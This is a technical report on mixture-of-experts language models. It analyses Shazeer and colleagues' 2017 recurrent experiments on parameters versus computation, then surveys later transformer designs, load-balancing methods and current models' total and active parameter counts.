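To test the two terms, Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts, four of them active per token, for ten passes through the billion-word benchmark at each of six settings:

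| w_importance | w_load | Busiest expert's load relative to the average | CV of load | CV of importance | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.80 | 3.01 | 3.04 | 39.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 35.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 35.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 35.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 35.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 35.7 |

An average expert receives 4/256 of the tokens, or 1.6%. Without a balancing loss, the busiest expert received 17.8 times as many, or about 28% of all tokens. A CV of 3.01 would result if about 25 experts shared the work equally and the other 231 received nothing. The model's perplexity was 39.8, almost the same as the 39.7 of a balanced model with only 32 experts, so most of the added parameters apparently did little to improve its predictions.

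Either loss alone was enough to restore the quality, and perplexity hardly changed when both weights rose from 0.01 to 1.0. In this model, at least, weighting balance heavily did not noticeably interfere with learning which expert suits which token. Raising the weights did reduce the busiest expert's load, from 1.37 to 1.07 times the average. This matters for speed because the other devices have to wait for the one with the most work.

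The balancing losses take effect only after some training steps, and an expert that gets too many tokens before then can exhaust a device's memory. Shazeer and colleagues therefore start with W_g and W_noise set to zero. Every score is then zero before noise is added, and the noise has a standard deviation of ln 2, about 0.69, so the first selections are random and roughly balanced.

For some translation experiments, the researchers needed exactly equal loads across experts because their computing system ran faster that way. In these models, each expert took the tokens with the highest gate values for it, up to a fixed number per batch, so a token could end up with more or fewer than k experts. A trained model may have to process inputs without a large batch to compare them with, so they also trained a threshold for each expert that approximates the same selection.

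### Keeping each expert's batch large

If each of b tokens selects k of n experts, an expert receives about kb/n tokens. Shazeer and colleagues call this the shrinking batch problem. With few tokens per expert, the chip spends most of its time loading parameters. Raising b is difficult because training must keep the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, in memory until the backward pass has used them.

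One remedy is to pool the batches of several devices. In ordinary data-parallel training, every device has a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the data. Shazeer and colleagues copy the LSTM layers and the router to every device but keep only one copy of each expert, with the experts spread across the devices. Each device sends its tokens to the devices that hold the selected experts. With d devices, an expert receives kbd/n tokens, d times as many as before.

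One model with 4,096 experts trained on 16 GPUs with about 300,000 words per batch. With four experts active per word, each expert received about 293 words per batch on average. Without pooling words across GPUs, an expert would have received only about 18 at a time, from a single GPU's share of the batch. Doubling both the experts and the devices leaves the batch per expert, the memory per device and the time per step unchanged, so the layer can grow as devices are added.

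In experiments on a larger corpus, Shazeer and colleagues increased the number of experts from 4,096 to 131,072 but kept the batch at about 2.5 million words, so the average number of words per expert fell from about 2,400 to 76. Measured speed fell from 1.07 to 0.30 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, and they consider the unchanged batch size the likely cause.

Another remedy is to run the mixture-of-experts layer on all the positions in a passage as one batch. The lower LSTM has to process the words in order, but the mixture-of-experts layer has no memory of its own, so it can run after the LSTM has finished the whole passage. The figure of 293 words per expert already includes this gain. If the sentences had 20 words each, processing one position at a time would reduce it to about 15. Batching positions works in training because the text is already known. When a model generates text, each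 new word depends on the previous one, so a large batch has to come from many separate texts.

A third remedy is to recompute activations instead of storing them. Together, four experts with 1,024 hidden units apiece produce 4,096 hidden activations per token, eight times the number of values in x. In the experiments on the larger corpus, Shazeer and colleagues discarded these activations and recomputed them in the backward pass. Recomputing them repeats one of the two matrix products in each expert's forward pass and adds about a sixth to the experts' training arithmetic. The saved memory can hold a larger batch or more parameters.

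They also reduced the memory needed by Adam, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Adam normally stores two running averages for every parameter, which triples the memory. They dropped one average and replaced the other with averages for each row and column of a matrix. For a 512 × 1,024 matrix, that means 1,536 numbers instead of 524,288. Together, these changes let them fit up to 1 billion parameters on each GPU.

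### Hidden width and network traffic

The experts stay where they are, so most of the network traffic consists of the vectors that they receive and return. An expert with input and output width w and hidden width h performs wh + hw = 2wh multiply-adds per token. It receives w numbers and returns w, so the ratio of computation to communication is

2wh / 2w = h

An expert performs one multiply-add per hidden unit for every number sent over the network, so increasing its hidden units from 1,024 to 8,192 raises the ratio of computation to communication eightfold. Longer token vectors do not improve this ratio, because they increase computation and communication by the same factor.

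To keep a device busy, the ratio of an expert's computation to the size of its input and output has to exceed the ratio of the device's computing speed to its network speed. Shazeer and colleagues say the second ratio may be thousands to one for GPUs. Their language model with 8,192 hidden units per expert ran at 1.56 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, while most of the models with 1,024 ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion. The researchers think the larger matrices probably explain the higher speed. But wider experts also raise the computation per token unless the layer runs fewer of them.

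### Routing in two levels

A single router has to score every expert, so its own cost rises with n. For 4,096 experts and vectors of 512 numbers, the matrix W_g alone would require 2.1 million multiply-adds per token, half as many as the four selected experts. Shazeer and colleagues avoid this by dividing the experts into groups. A primary router selects groups, and each selected group has its own router that selects experts within it:

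y = Σᵢ Σⱼ G_primary(x)ᵢ × Gᵢ(x)ⱼ × Eᵢⱼ(x)

Eᵢⱼ is expert j in group i. If a group has a gate value of 0.6 and an expert in it has a gate value of 0.7, the expert's output has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The model with 4,096 experts has 16 groups of 256. The primary router selects two groups, and the router in each of these selects two experts, so four experts run. Scoring takes 512 × 16 + 2 × 512 × 256 = 270,336 multiply-adds, about an eighth as many as a flat router would need. Counting the noise matrices doubles this to about 0.54 million, which agrees with the reported increase in the whole model's computation from 8.4 million multiply-adds per token with 32 experts to 8.9 million with 4,096. Each GPU holds all the experts in one group.

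A two-level router has to choose its four experts in pairs from two groups, whereas a flat router can choose any four. This restriction seems to raise perplexity only slightly. With 256 experts, the two-level model reached 36.0 and the flat one 35.7.

The balancing losses also need a small change. An expert's importance becomes the product of its two gate values, summed over the tokens in the batch. Its estimated load is the load of its group multiplied by the fraction of the group's tokens that go to that expert. Using only the estimate from the group's own router would be simpler but would provide no gradient for the primary router.

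### Why the experts stay outside the recurrence

In this design, the experts process the output of one recurrent layer and pass their results to the next. They do not help compute the lower LSTM's memory, so the experts selected for one word do not affect the mixture-of-experts layer's input for the next word. The mixture-of-experts layer can therefore process all the positions together.

Shazeer and colleagues suspected that replacing the weight matrices inside an LSTM with experts might give even more powerful models, but they did not build one. In such a model, the experts' input at each word would depend on their output for the previous word, so they could not process all the positions of a passage as one batch.

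They suggested compensating for this by fitting more sequences into each batch, with a method that reduces the memory each sequence needs. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that stores a recurrent network's state at only some positions and recomputes the steps between them during the backward pass. With room for only one stored state, a sequence of 1,000 steps would require 500,500 forward steps. The method chooses the best positions for the memory available, and at this length it uses 95% less memory than standard backpropagation through time and takes about a third longer. This would allow larger batches, but the steps within each sequence would still have to run one after another.

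Later researchers have combined experts with recurrence in other ways. *Routing Mamba* (2025) places the experts in the projection matrices of state-space layers, a newer type of recurrent layer, and *MoxE* (2025) uses recurrent networks as experts.

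## What the recurrent experiments show about parameters and computation

Testing the two forms of the claim requires two series of models, one that increases total parameters at constant computation and one that increases computation at constant total parameters. Shazeer and colleagues trained both series on the billion-word news benchmark, with ten passes through the text for every model. Their parameter and operation counts exclude the vocabulary tables.

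### More parameters at constant computation

The models in the first series have between 4 and 4,096 experts and run four of them on each word. The smallest model is therefore dense, since it runs all its experts. Computation stays between 8.4 and 8.9 million multiply-adds per word while the number of parameters rises 512-fold. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published perplexities and do not appear in the paper.

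| Experts | Parameters outside the tables | Test perplexity | Loss (nats) | Fall in loss per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 million | 45.0 | 3.81 | |
| 32 | 37.8 million | 39.7 | 3.68 | 0.058 |
| 256, one router | 273 million | 35.7 | 3.58 | 0.037 |
| 256, two-level routing | 273 million | 36.0 | 3.58 | |
| 1,024, two-level routing | 1.08 billion | 34.6 | 3.54 | 0.020 |
| 4,096, two-level routing | 4.30 billion | 34.1 | 3.53 | 0.007 |

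The loss fell by 0.28 nats over nine doublings, an average of about 0.03 per doubling, but most of the improvement came from the early doublings. The last 3.2 billion parameters lowered perplexity by only 0.5.

The small difference between 1,024 and 4,096 experts is hard to interpret, because the arrangement of the layers alone can matter more. Shazeer and colleagues trained four other dense models with 8.4 to 9.4 million multiply-adds per word. Three replaced the experts with a wider block, a deeper block or more LSTM layers, and the fourth used a single large LSTM layer. Their perplexities ranged from 44.7 to 46.1, a spread of 0.03 nats. The whole fall in perplexity from 45.0 to 34.1 is about nine times this spread.

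### More computation at constant parameters

For the second series, the researchers kept the parameters outside the tables at about 4.3 billion and raised computation 16-fold. They had to change several other things to do so:

| Multiply-adds per word | Experts | Hidden units per expert | Units per LSTM layer | Table width | Dropout | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 million | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 0.2 | 34.1 |
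| 33.8 million | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 31.3 |
| 142.7 million | 256 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.4 | 28.0 |

By the same arithmetic, the loss fell by 0.20 nats over four doublings of computation, or about 0.05 per doubling. The gain per doubling was about 0.045 in the first step and 0.054 in the second, so it did not shrink. At this size, doubling the computation lowered the loss about seven times as much as doubling the parameters had at the end of the first series. For a small dense model, however, adding parameters was at least as effective as adding computation, since the first doublings of parameters lowered the loss by 0.058 each.

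The second series is less well controlled than the first. Larger LSTM layers have more memory as well as more arithmetic, and the experts became fewer and wider. The researchers also tuned the rate of dropout for each model, and the rate rose. Dropout reduces overfitting by randomly setting some of the numbers passed between layers to zero during training. The result therefore measures the effect of making the network bigger in general while keeping the number of stored parameters about the same.

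Doubling the table width also raised the total parameter count, including the tables, from 5.1 to 6.0 billion. At the rate of improvement seen at the end of the first series, the extra 0.9 billion parameters would lower the loss by well under 0.01 nats, so they cannot explain a fall of 0.20 nats. The gain per doubling of computation also depends on what counts as computation. If the model scores the whole vocabulary, computation rises only 2.3-fold across the series, and the gain becomes about 0.16 nats per doubling.

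The dense LSTM with 151 million parameters from Jozefowicz and colleagues completes a two-by-two comparison, again after ten passes:

| Multiply-adds per word | Dense model | Model with about 4.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 million | 45.0 | 34.1 |
| 143 to 151 million | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Increasing the number of parameters 512-fold without adding computation worked about as well as increasing both the parameters and the computation of a dense model 18-fold. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone.

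Extra parameters also seem to have helped the larger network more. In the bottom row, going from 151 million to 4.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.044 nats per doubling. At the lower level of computation, going from 273 million to 4.3 billion lowered it by only 0.014 per doubling. This comparison is rough because the dense LSTM differs in architecture and training method. The training method probably matters little, at least for small models. When Shazeer and colleagues retrained one of the earlier LSTMs with their own method, its perplexity after ten passes was 44.7, compared with 45.0 originally.

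### The same experiment with more text

The benchmark has only 829 million words, and models with billions of parameters were trained on it for ten passes. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the shortage of text caused the diminishing returns. They repeated the first series with a single pass through about 100 billion words from Google's internal news corpus, and extended it to 131,072 experts. The dense baseline has four LSTM layers and no experts. The gains per doubling were again calculated for this report.

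| Experts | Parameters outside the tables | Perplexity after 10 billion words | Fall in loss per doubling | Perplexity after 100 billion words | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4 million | 54.5 | | 47.0 | |
| 32 | 37.8 million | 48.5 | 0.054 | 40.4 | 0.070 |
| 256 | 273 million | 42.8 | 0.044 | 35.3 | 0.047 |
| 1,024 | 1.08 billion | 40.3 | 0.030 | 32.7 | 0.039 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 38.9 | 0.018 | 30.9 | 0.028 |
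| 16,384 | 17.2 billion | 38.2 | 0.009 | 29.7 | 0.020 |
| 65,536 | 68.8 billion | 38.2 | 0.000 | 28.9 | 0.014 |
| 131,072 | 137.6 billion | 39.8 | −0.041 | 29.2 | −0.010 |

After training on 100 billion words, the model with 68.8 billion parameters had a perplexity 39% lower than the baseline's, with only about 10% more computation. Each increase in parameters up to that size brought a larger gain than it had after 10 billion words, so the value of extra parameters depends on the amount of training text. Even so, between 1 and 69 billion parameters, each fourfold increase still brought only about 70% of the gain from the previous one.

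Repeating text also seems to reduce the gain from adding experts. Ten passes through the benchmark total 8.3 billion words, close to the 10 billion in the middle columns, but going from 1,024 to 4,096 experts gained 0.007 per doubling with repeated text and 0.018 with new text. The two corpora and their vocabularies differ, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

The largest model performed worse than the one half its size. Shazeer and colleagues suggest that it may have been too sparse. It had 131,072 experts and ran four on each word, so the average expert, with about 1 million parameters to train, processed only about 3 million words in the entire run. After the first 10 billion words of training, the average expert had processed about 300,000, and the largest model trailed the smaller one by four times as much as it did at the end. With more text, the model could probably have used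 more experts before its performance declined, but the experiment cannot establish this.

### Count models, with almost no computation

An n-gram count model is the extreme case of storage without computation. A 5-gram model looks up the last four words, and if they are rare or missing in the training text, it relies more on shorter runs of words. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) lists a model with 1.1 billion stored runs as having 1.76 billion parameters, about 1.6 per run.

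More parameters help even here. With Katz smoothing, a method of handling rare runs, cutting the table from 1.1 billion runs to 15 million raised perplexity from 79.9 to 127.5. On average, each doubling of the table lowers the loss by roughly 0.08 nats, with hardly any computation at either size.

For the larger news corpus, Shazeer and colleagues include a 5-gram model with 76 billion parameters and about ten operations per word. It reached a perplexity of 45.3, slightly better than the 47.0 of the dense LSTM baseline, which has about 0.1 billion parameters including its tables. The 5-gram model had a small advantage in training data, with 130 billion words against at most 100 billion for the neural models. When both models used about a tenth of the text, the 5-gram model was much worse than the LSTM, with a perplexity of 67.1 against 54.5.

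So a very large table can make up for nearly all the computation of a small recurrent network, but it cannot match a network that has both many parameters and more computation. The mixture-of-experts model with 68.8 billion parameters has slightly fewer parameters than the count model but performs 9.2 million multiply-adds per word. It reached a perplexity of 28.9, which is 0.45 nats per word better than the count model. One reason is that a count model treats each run of words separately, so what it stores about "the red car" does not help with "the blue car". Jozefowicz's team found that their best LSTM beat a 5-gram model on words of every frequency, with the largest advantage on rare words.

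Chelba and colleagues also trained hybrids that combine a small recurrent network with a huge set of n-gram features. Here too, computation made a clear difference while the parameter count stayed almost constant, at about 20 billion. Enlarging the network from 256 to 1,024 units lowered perplexity from 58.3 to 51.3.

Stored counts still contain some information that neural models miss. Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered perplexity from 26.1 to 25.1 by adding a 5-gram model to an average of ten LSTMs. *Infini-gram* (2024) extends this approach to 5 trillion tokens of text and runs of any length. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and predicts from what followed it there. Its top prediction is correct 47% of the time, and combining it with neural language models greatly reduces their perplexity.

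### The "6% of the computation" claim

Shazeer and colleagues write that their cheapest model with 4.3 billion parameters beat the best published result while "requiring only 6% of the computation". That figure leaves out the output table, and other ways of counting give different ratios:

| Measure | Mixture of experts | Dense LSTM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per word, without the output table | 8.9 million | 151 million | 6% |
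| The same, plus 8,193 sampled output scores | 13.1 million | 159 million | 8% |
| The same, plus all 793,471 output scores | 415 million | 964 million | 43% |
| GPU-hours for ten passes | 240 | 1,888 | 13% |

The second row describes training, assuming both models sampled the same number of words. Multiplying each model's GPU-hours by its measured speed gives a ratio of about 9%, which supports this estimate. The ratio of GPU-hours alone is 13%, because the chips ran the mixture-of-experts model less efficiently. The third row applies when a model has to produce full probabilities. Most of the saving there comes from the mixture-of-experts model's output table being half as wide, not from the experts.

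The comparison is also between the two models after only ten passes, when their perplexities were 34.1 and 34.7. The LSTM was still far from fully trained, and its perplexity fell to 30.6 after 100 passes. Neither the model that used the least computation nor the one with 33.8 million multiply-adds reached 30.6 in ten passes, and the researchers did not train either for longer.

The mixture-of-experts model that uses the most computation is better evidence for experts. It needs about as much computation per word as the LSTM and reached a perplexity of 28.0 after 47 hours on 32 GPUs. Jozefowicz and colleagues needed about three weeks on the same number of GPUs for their best results. With about the same computation per word, the additional parameters gave a better model in about a tenth of the time.

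### Translation

Shazeer and colleagues also added experts to Google's recurrent translation system, which has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. They reduced the LSTM layers from 9 to 3 in the encoder and from 8 to 2 in the decoder, and gave each part a mixture-of-experts layer with up to 2,048 experts. Total parameters rose from 278 million to 8.7 billion, while computation fell from 214 million to 85 million multiply-adds per token.

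The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. On a public English-to-French test, the new model scored 40.56 and the original 39.22. Perplexity fell from 2.79 to 2.63, which is a 0.06-nat drop in loss. On English to German, the new model scored 26.03 and the original 24.91. On Google's own English-to-French data, the new model scored about one point higher after one day of training than the original had after six.

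Leaving out the output table matters much less here because the vocabulary has only 32,000 word pieces. Including the table changes the ratio of computation from 40% to about 41%.

The French improvement seems larger than the variation between training runs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports an average BLEU score of 38.95 over eight runs of the original model, with a maximum of 39.37. Still, a gain of about one point may make little difference to people reading the translations. In the same paper, further training with reinforcement learning raised the score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings on 500 examples did not improve.

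A third experiment used one model for twelve language pairs. The mixture-of-experts model had 8.7 billion parameters and used about half the computation of a dense multilingual model. Its perplexity was 3.35, compared with 4.14 for the dense model, and its BLEU scores were higher on 11 of the 12 pairs. It did worse on English to Korean, which the researchers attribute to repeating a small set of examples too often. It also beat separate dense models, each trained for a single pair, on 8 of the 12, although those models together had 3.3 billion parameters and twelve times as much training.

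These are strong results for added parameters, but they are less controlled than the language-modelling series because the models with and without experts also differ in depth, layer width and computation. The best evidence from this design is that perplexity kept improving as the number of experts approached 2,048 at 85 million multiply-adds.

### Which form of the claim survives

The data support the weak form. With the same computation and training text, adding experts lowered the loss over a several-thousandfold range, with diminishing returns that set in later when there was more text. The data contradict the strong form, even for similar networks, because at about 4.3 billion parameters the models with more computation were much better.

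Later dense models on the same benchmark also suggest that more computation improves results at a similar parameter count. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018) describes a transformer with 4.9 billion parameters that reached a perplexity of 24.0 on development data after ten passes over the training data. The best mixture-of-experts model has about as many parameters and reached a perplexity of 28.0. Because the transformer is dense, it does roughly 20 or more times as much computation per word. It also uses attention instead of recurrence, so computation is only one possible reason for the improvement.

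*Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) reports a perplexity of 25.2 for a transformer with only 331 million parameters, including its tables. The model's layer sizes imply about 200 million multiply-adds per word outside the tables, 1.4 times as many as the best mixture-of-experts model. It also trained for roughly 160 passes over the data instead of ten, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of parameters. The paper also includes a more controlled comparison, in which the transformer layers stayed the same. Giving rare words shorter vectors and sharing vectors between input and output cut the total from 533 to 331 million parameters, and perplexity fell from 27.1 to 25.6.

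More recent recurrent models also fit the weak form. In *Routing Mamba*, a model with 10 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, performed as well as a dense model with more than 2.3 times as many active parameters, or about 3 billion. The inactive parameters helped, but probably much less than the same number of active ones would have.

In *Swimba*, Du, Chitty-Venkata and colleagues (2026) added experts to the recurrent layers of a finished 8-billion-parameter model, which raised the total to 14 billion parameters with similar computation per token. Average scores on standard tests improved only slightly. For example, accuracy on difficult school science questions rose from 56.5% to 59.5%, while accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 85.5% to 84.9%. The researchers trained the new parameters after copying the old ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

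Even the weak form requires a suitable design. *Routing Mamba* tested recurrent layers in which each projection matrix had its own experts and router. The added parameters generally failed to lower perplexity and often raised it. The model improved only when the matrices shared one routing decision, so that a token used matching experts throughout the layer.

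## Experts in transformers, from 2020 to 2026

The mixture-of-experts layer of 2017 was an extra layer between two recurrent ones. In a transformer, a router and several feed-forward blocks replace the single feed-forward block in each layer, and the attention part stays the same. In the standard shape, the feed-forward block holds two-thirds of a layer's parameters, so multiplying it enlarges the model quickly. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a 360-billion-parameter design in which the experts hold about 97% of the weights.

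Transformers also suit experts better than recurrent networks do. Because attention has no running memory, a mixture layer at any depth can process a whole training passage as one batch. The 2017 language models had one such layer, while a transformer can have one at every level. Each mixture layer has its own router and experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next.

*GShard* (2020), by Dmitry Lepikhin and colleagues, and *Switch Transformers* established this arrangement. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it, mixture layers replaced the feed-forward blocks at intervals, each expert was as large as an ordinary block, and each token went to one or two of them. Both designs used a single balancing loss where the 2017 layer had two:

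L_balance = n × Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is 1 when all experts have equal shares and n when one expert gets everything.

Mixtral 8x7B, released openly in 2023, is a simple example of the early pattern. Each layer has eight experts that expand a vector of 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and map it back, and the router selects two of them for each token. Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, points out that the name is misleading. The model has about 47 billion parameters, not 56 billion, because the eight experts share one set of attention layers and embeddings. About 13 billion are active for each token. Mixtral does twice as much feed-forward arithmetic per token as Mistral 7B, a dense model whose feed-forward blocks are each the size of one expert, but a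 quarter of what running all eight experts would take.

### Many small experts and a few shared ones

When two of eight experts run for each token, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, so it has to handle very different kinds of text. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) splits each expert's hidden units among m smaller experts and runs m times as many experts for each token. The total parameter count and the experts' arithmetic per token stay the same, but the router can choose experts more precisely.

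With two of eight experts, the router has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible combinations. If each expert is cut into eight, the layer has 64 small experts and runs 16 of them, which gives

64! / (16! × 48!) ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴

combinations, or about 489 trillion, for the same storage and nearly the same computation.

However, the number of combinations is a poor guide to quality. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares expert sizes while keeping total and active parameters approximately fixed. In a model with 18 layers, running 8 of 128 experts worked best. The loss was 1.04% higher with 4 of 64 larger experts. It was also 0.58% higher with 32 of 512 smaller ones, even though that raises the number of combinations from about 10¹² to more than 10⁵⁰. In a smaller model with 8 layers, running 16 of 256 experts worked best.

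Smaller experts do not solve the problem of duplicated knowledge. Nearly every token needs some of the same basic processing, so many experts may end up learning it separately. *DeepSeekMoE* therefore sets aside a few shared experts that process every token without going through the router, which leaves the routed experts free to specialise:

y = Σ (shared experts) Eⱼ(x) + Σ (selected experts) gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

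Here gᵢ is the gate value of a selected expert. The shared experts act as a small dense block that runs alongside the routed experts.

### Balancing with router biases

In the 2017 experiments, perplexity hardly changed when the weights of the balancing losses were increased a hundredfold. But according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), a strong balancing loss can harm performance on the main task when its gradients conflict with specialisation, while a weak one may leave the load uneven.

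Lean Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek proposed a way round this in 2024. Each expert gets a bias bᵢ, which the layer adds to the router's score sᵢ when it selects experts but not when it calculates gate values. An expert with a score of 0.50 and a bias of 0.03 therefore beats one with a score of 0.52 and no bias, but its output still gets the weight that belongs to 0.50. After each batch, a simple rule adjusts the biases:

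bᵢ ← bᵢ − γ × sign(Fᵢ − 1/n)

Fᵢ is the share of the load sent to expert i. The rule lowers the biases of overloaded experts by γ and raises those of underloaded experts by the same amount. The biases need no gradient, so balancing no longer interferes directly with the training signal. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, combines this rule with a balancing loss for each sequence.

The rule still requires choosing γ. Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, notes that the recommended value of 0.001 depends on the router using sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The bias also moves by the same amount whether an expert has 1% too many tokens or ten times too many, so at 0.001 per batch, a correction of 0.5 takes 500 batches. According to Su, a model's first layers are often hard to balance this way, which is one reason some designers leave them dense.

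### Balancing with quotas

Su's alternative, quantile balancing, calculates the biases directly. If m tokens each select k of n experts, a perfectly balanced expert has a quota of mk/n tokens. With xᵢⱼ = 1 if token i goes to expert j and 0 otherwise, the method looks for the assignment with the highest total score that fills every quota exactly:

maximise Σ xᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = k for every token and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = mk/n for every expert

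This is a linear programming problem, and its solution can be described by one number βⱼ for each expert. If the layer subtracts βⱼ from that expert's scores and then sends each token to its k highest-scoring experts, the assignment meets the quotas.

Suppose four tokens each choose one of two experts, and each expert has a quota of two tokens. Expert A's scores for the tokens are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and expert B's are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. All four tokens would choose A, which leads by 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting any number between 0.2 and 0.5, such as 0.3, from A's scores leaves A ahead for only the first two tokens.

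With more experts, the method first finds each token's cutoff, the (k+1)th-highest adjusted score, which an expert has to exceed to be among the top k. It then sets βⱼ so that expert j's scores exceed the cutoffs by more than βⱼ for a share k/n of the tokens. βⱼ is thus a quantile of these margins, which gives the method its name. The method has no step size to tune, and it makes a large correction to a badly overloaded expert at once.

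The balance is still not exact, because training has to route each batch with the βⱼ from the previous batch. Otherwise, later tokens in a passage could influence the routing of earlier ones. Su found that the method balanced even the first layer well, but usually had no significant advantage in layers that the older rule could already balance.

The quantile is also hard to compute when millions of margins are spread across many devices. Su suggests calculating it for smaller batches and averaging the results, but an average of quantiles generally differs from the quantile of all the data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, instead pools histograms of the margins from all devices, which is accurate to the width of a histogram bin. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets the exact value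 by counting the margins twice, first by the leading 8 bits of each 16-bit number and then by the last 8.

They tested this on a model with 7.5 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active. After 100 billion tokens of training, the busiest expert in the worst layer had 1.74 times the average load with exact quantiles and 1.92 times with averaged ones. Those figures cover all the tokens in a training step. Within the small batch that a single group of devices processes together, the busiest expert still had 6.38 times the average load. A bias that is the same for every batch cannot correct this, because one batch may consist largely of program code and the next of news.

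Neitemeier and colleagues therefore also add each expert's load error in the small batch directly to the gradient of its scores. This lowered the figure from 6.38 to 4.52, but the model's average loss on six benchmarks was about 2% higher. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the same correction lowered the busiest load from 6.14 to 5.15, and average accuracy was 48.56% with it and 48.25% without. Each result comes from a single run, so these differences in quality may be due to chance.

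### Experts in a compressed space

The size of each expert also depends on the width of the vectors that it reads and returns. Running a mixture model often takes longer to load expert weights and send vectors between chips than to do the arithmetic, and both of these costs grow with the width. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, a design from the chip company NVIDIA, reduce the width that the experts work with. A shared matrix compresses each token's vector from d numbers to ℓ, the selected experts process the short vector, and a second shared matrix expands the sum of their outputs back to d:

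y = W_up × Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(W_down x) + the output of the shared experts

The router and the shared experts still read the full vector. Elango and colleagues shortened the vectors rather than using fewer active experts or fewer hidden units in each, because either alternative would reduce the number of hidden units that process a token.

They then use the saved computation to run more experts. Their larger transformer has a width of 4,096 and originally ran 6 of 128 experts per token, each with 2,688 hidden units. Each expert took 2 × 4,096 × 2,688, or about 22 million, multiply-adds. Shortening the vectors to 1,024 numbers reduces this to 5.5 million, so the new version can run 24 of 512 experts per token with the same 132 million multiply-adds per layer. The two shared matrices add about 8.4 million.

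| Version | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts, 6 of 128 | 94.4 billion | 8.47 billion | 29.3% | 59.0% | 40.3% | 64.4% |
| Compressed, 24 of 512 | 94.8 billion | 8.44 billion | 34.9% | 62.2% | 41.5% | 64.9% |
| Compressed, 6 of 512 | 94.8 billion | 5.62 billion | 34.8% | 61.1% | 40.7% | 63.6% |

These scores are from models trained on 300 billion tokens. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Compression helped most on these two and hardly at all on mathematics. In a second pair of models, which combined attention with recurrent layers and were trained on 1 trillion tokens, the version with more active experts also scored higher on every test.

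In a smaller model, the loss stayed about the same only up to fourfold compression, and only if the number of experts grew by the same factor. With the original number of experts, fourfold compression clearly made the model worse. The extra steps also slowed the model somewhat. On two H100 chips, the compressed model was 12% slower when it served one request at a time and 6% slower when it served 128, though it was slightly faster at some loads in between. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that Elango and colleagues chose the factor of four by experiment and gave no general rule for choosing the compressed width and the number of hidden units together.

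Kimi K3, the largest model to adopt the idea, compresses vectors only by half. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a full width of 7,168, a compressed width of 3,584 and 3,072 hidden units per expert. Each expert has three matrices and therefore about 33 million parameters, so the 896 experts in one layer have 29.6 billion. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the compressed path puts nearly four matrix multiplications in a row, which made the numbers inside the network grow out of control at this size. Moonshot AI rescaled the vectors before expanding them and changed the function inside the experts to limit large values.

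### Total and active parameters in current models

The table below lists six openly described models. The figures for Mixtral come from Deng, and those for DeepSeek-V3 come from a blog post, *Mixture-of-Experts*. The makers of the other four models published their figures in *Kimi K3* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) for LongCat-Flash-Lite, and Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) for Marin.

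| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 68.5 billion | 2.9 to 4.5 billion | 4.2% to 6.6% | 12 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
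| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% | 8 of 384 |

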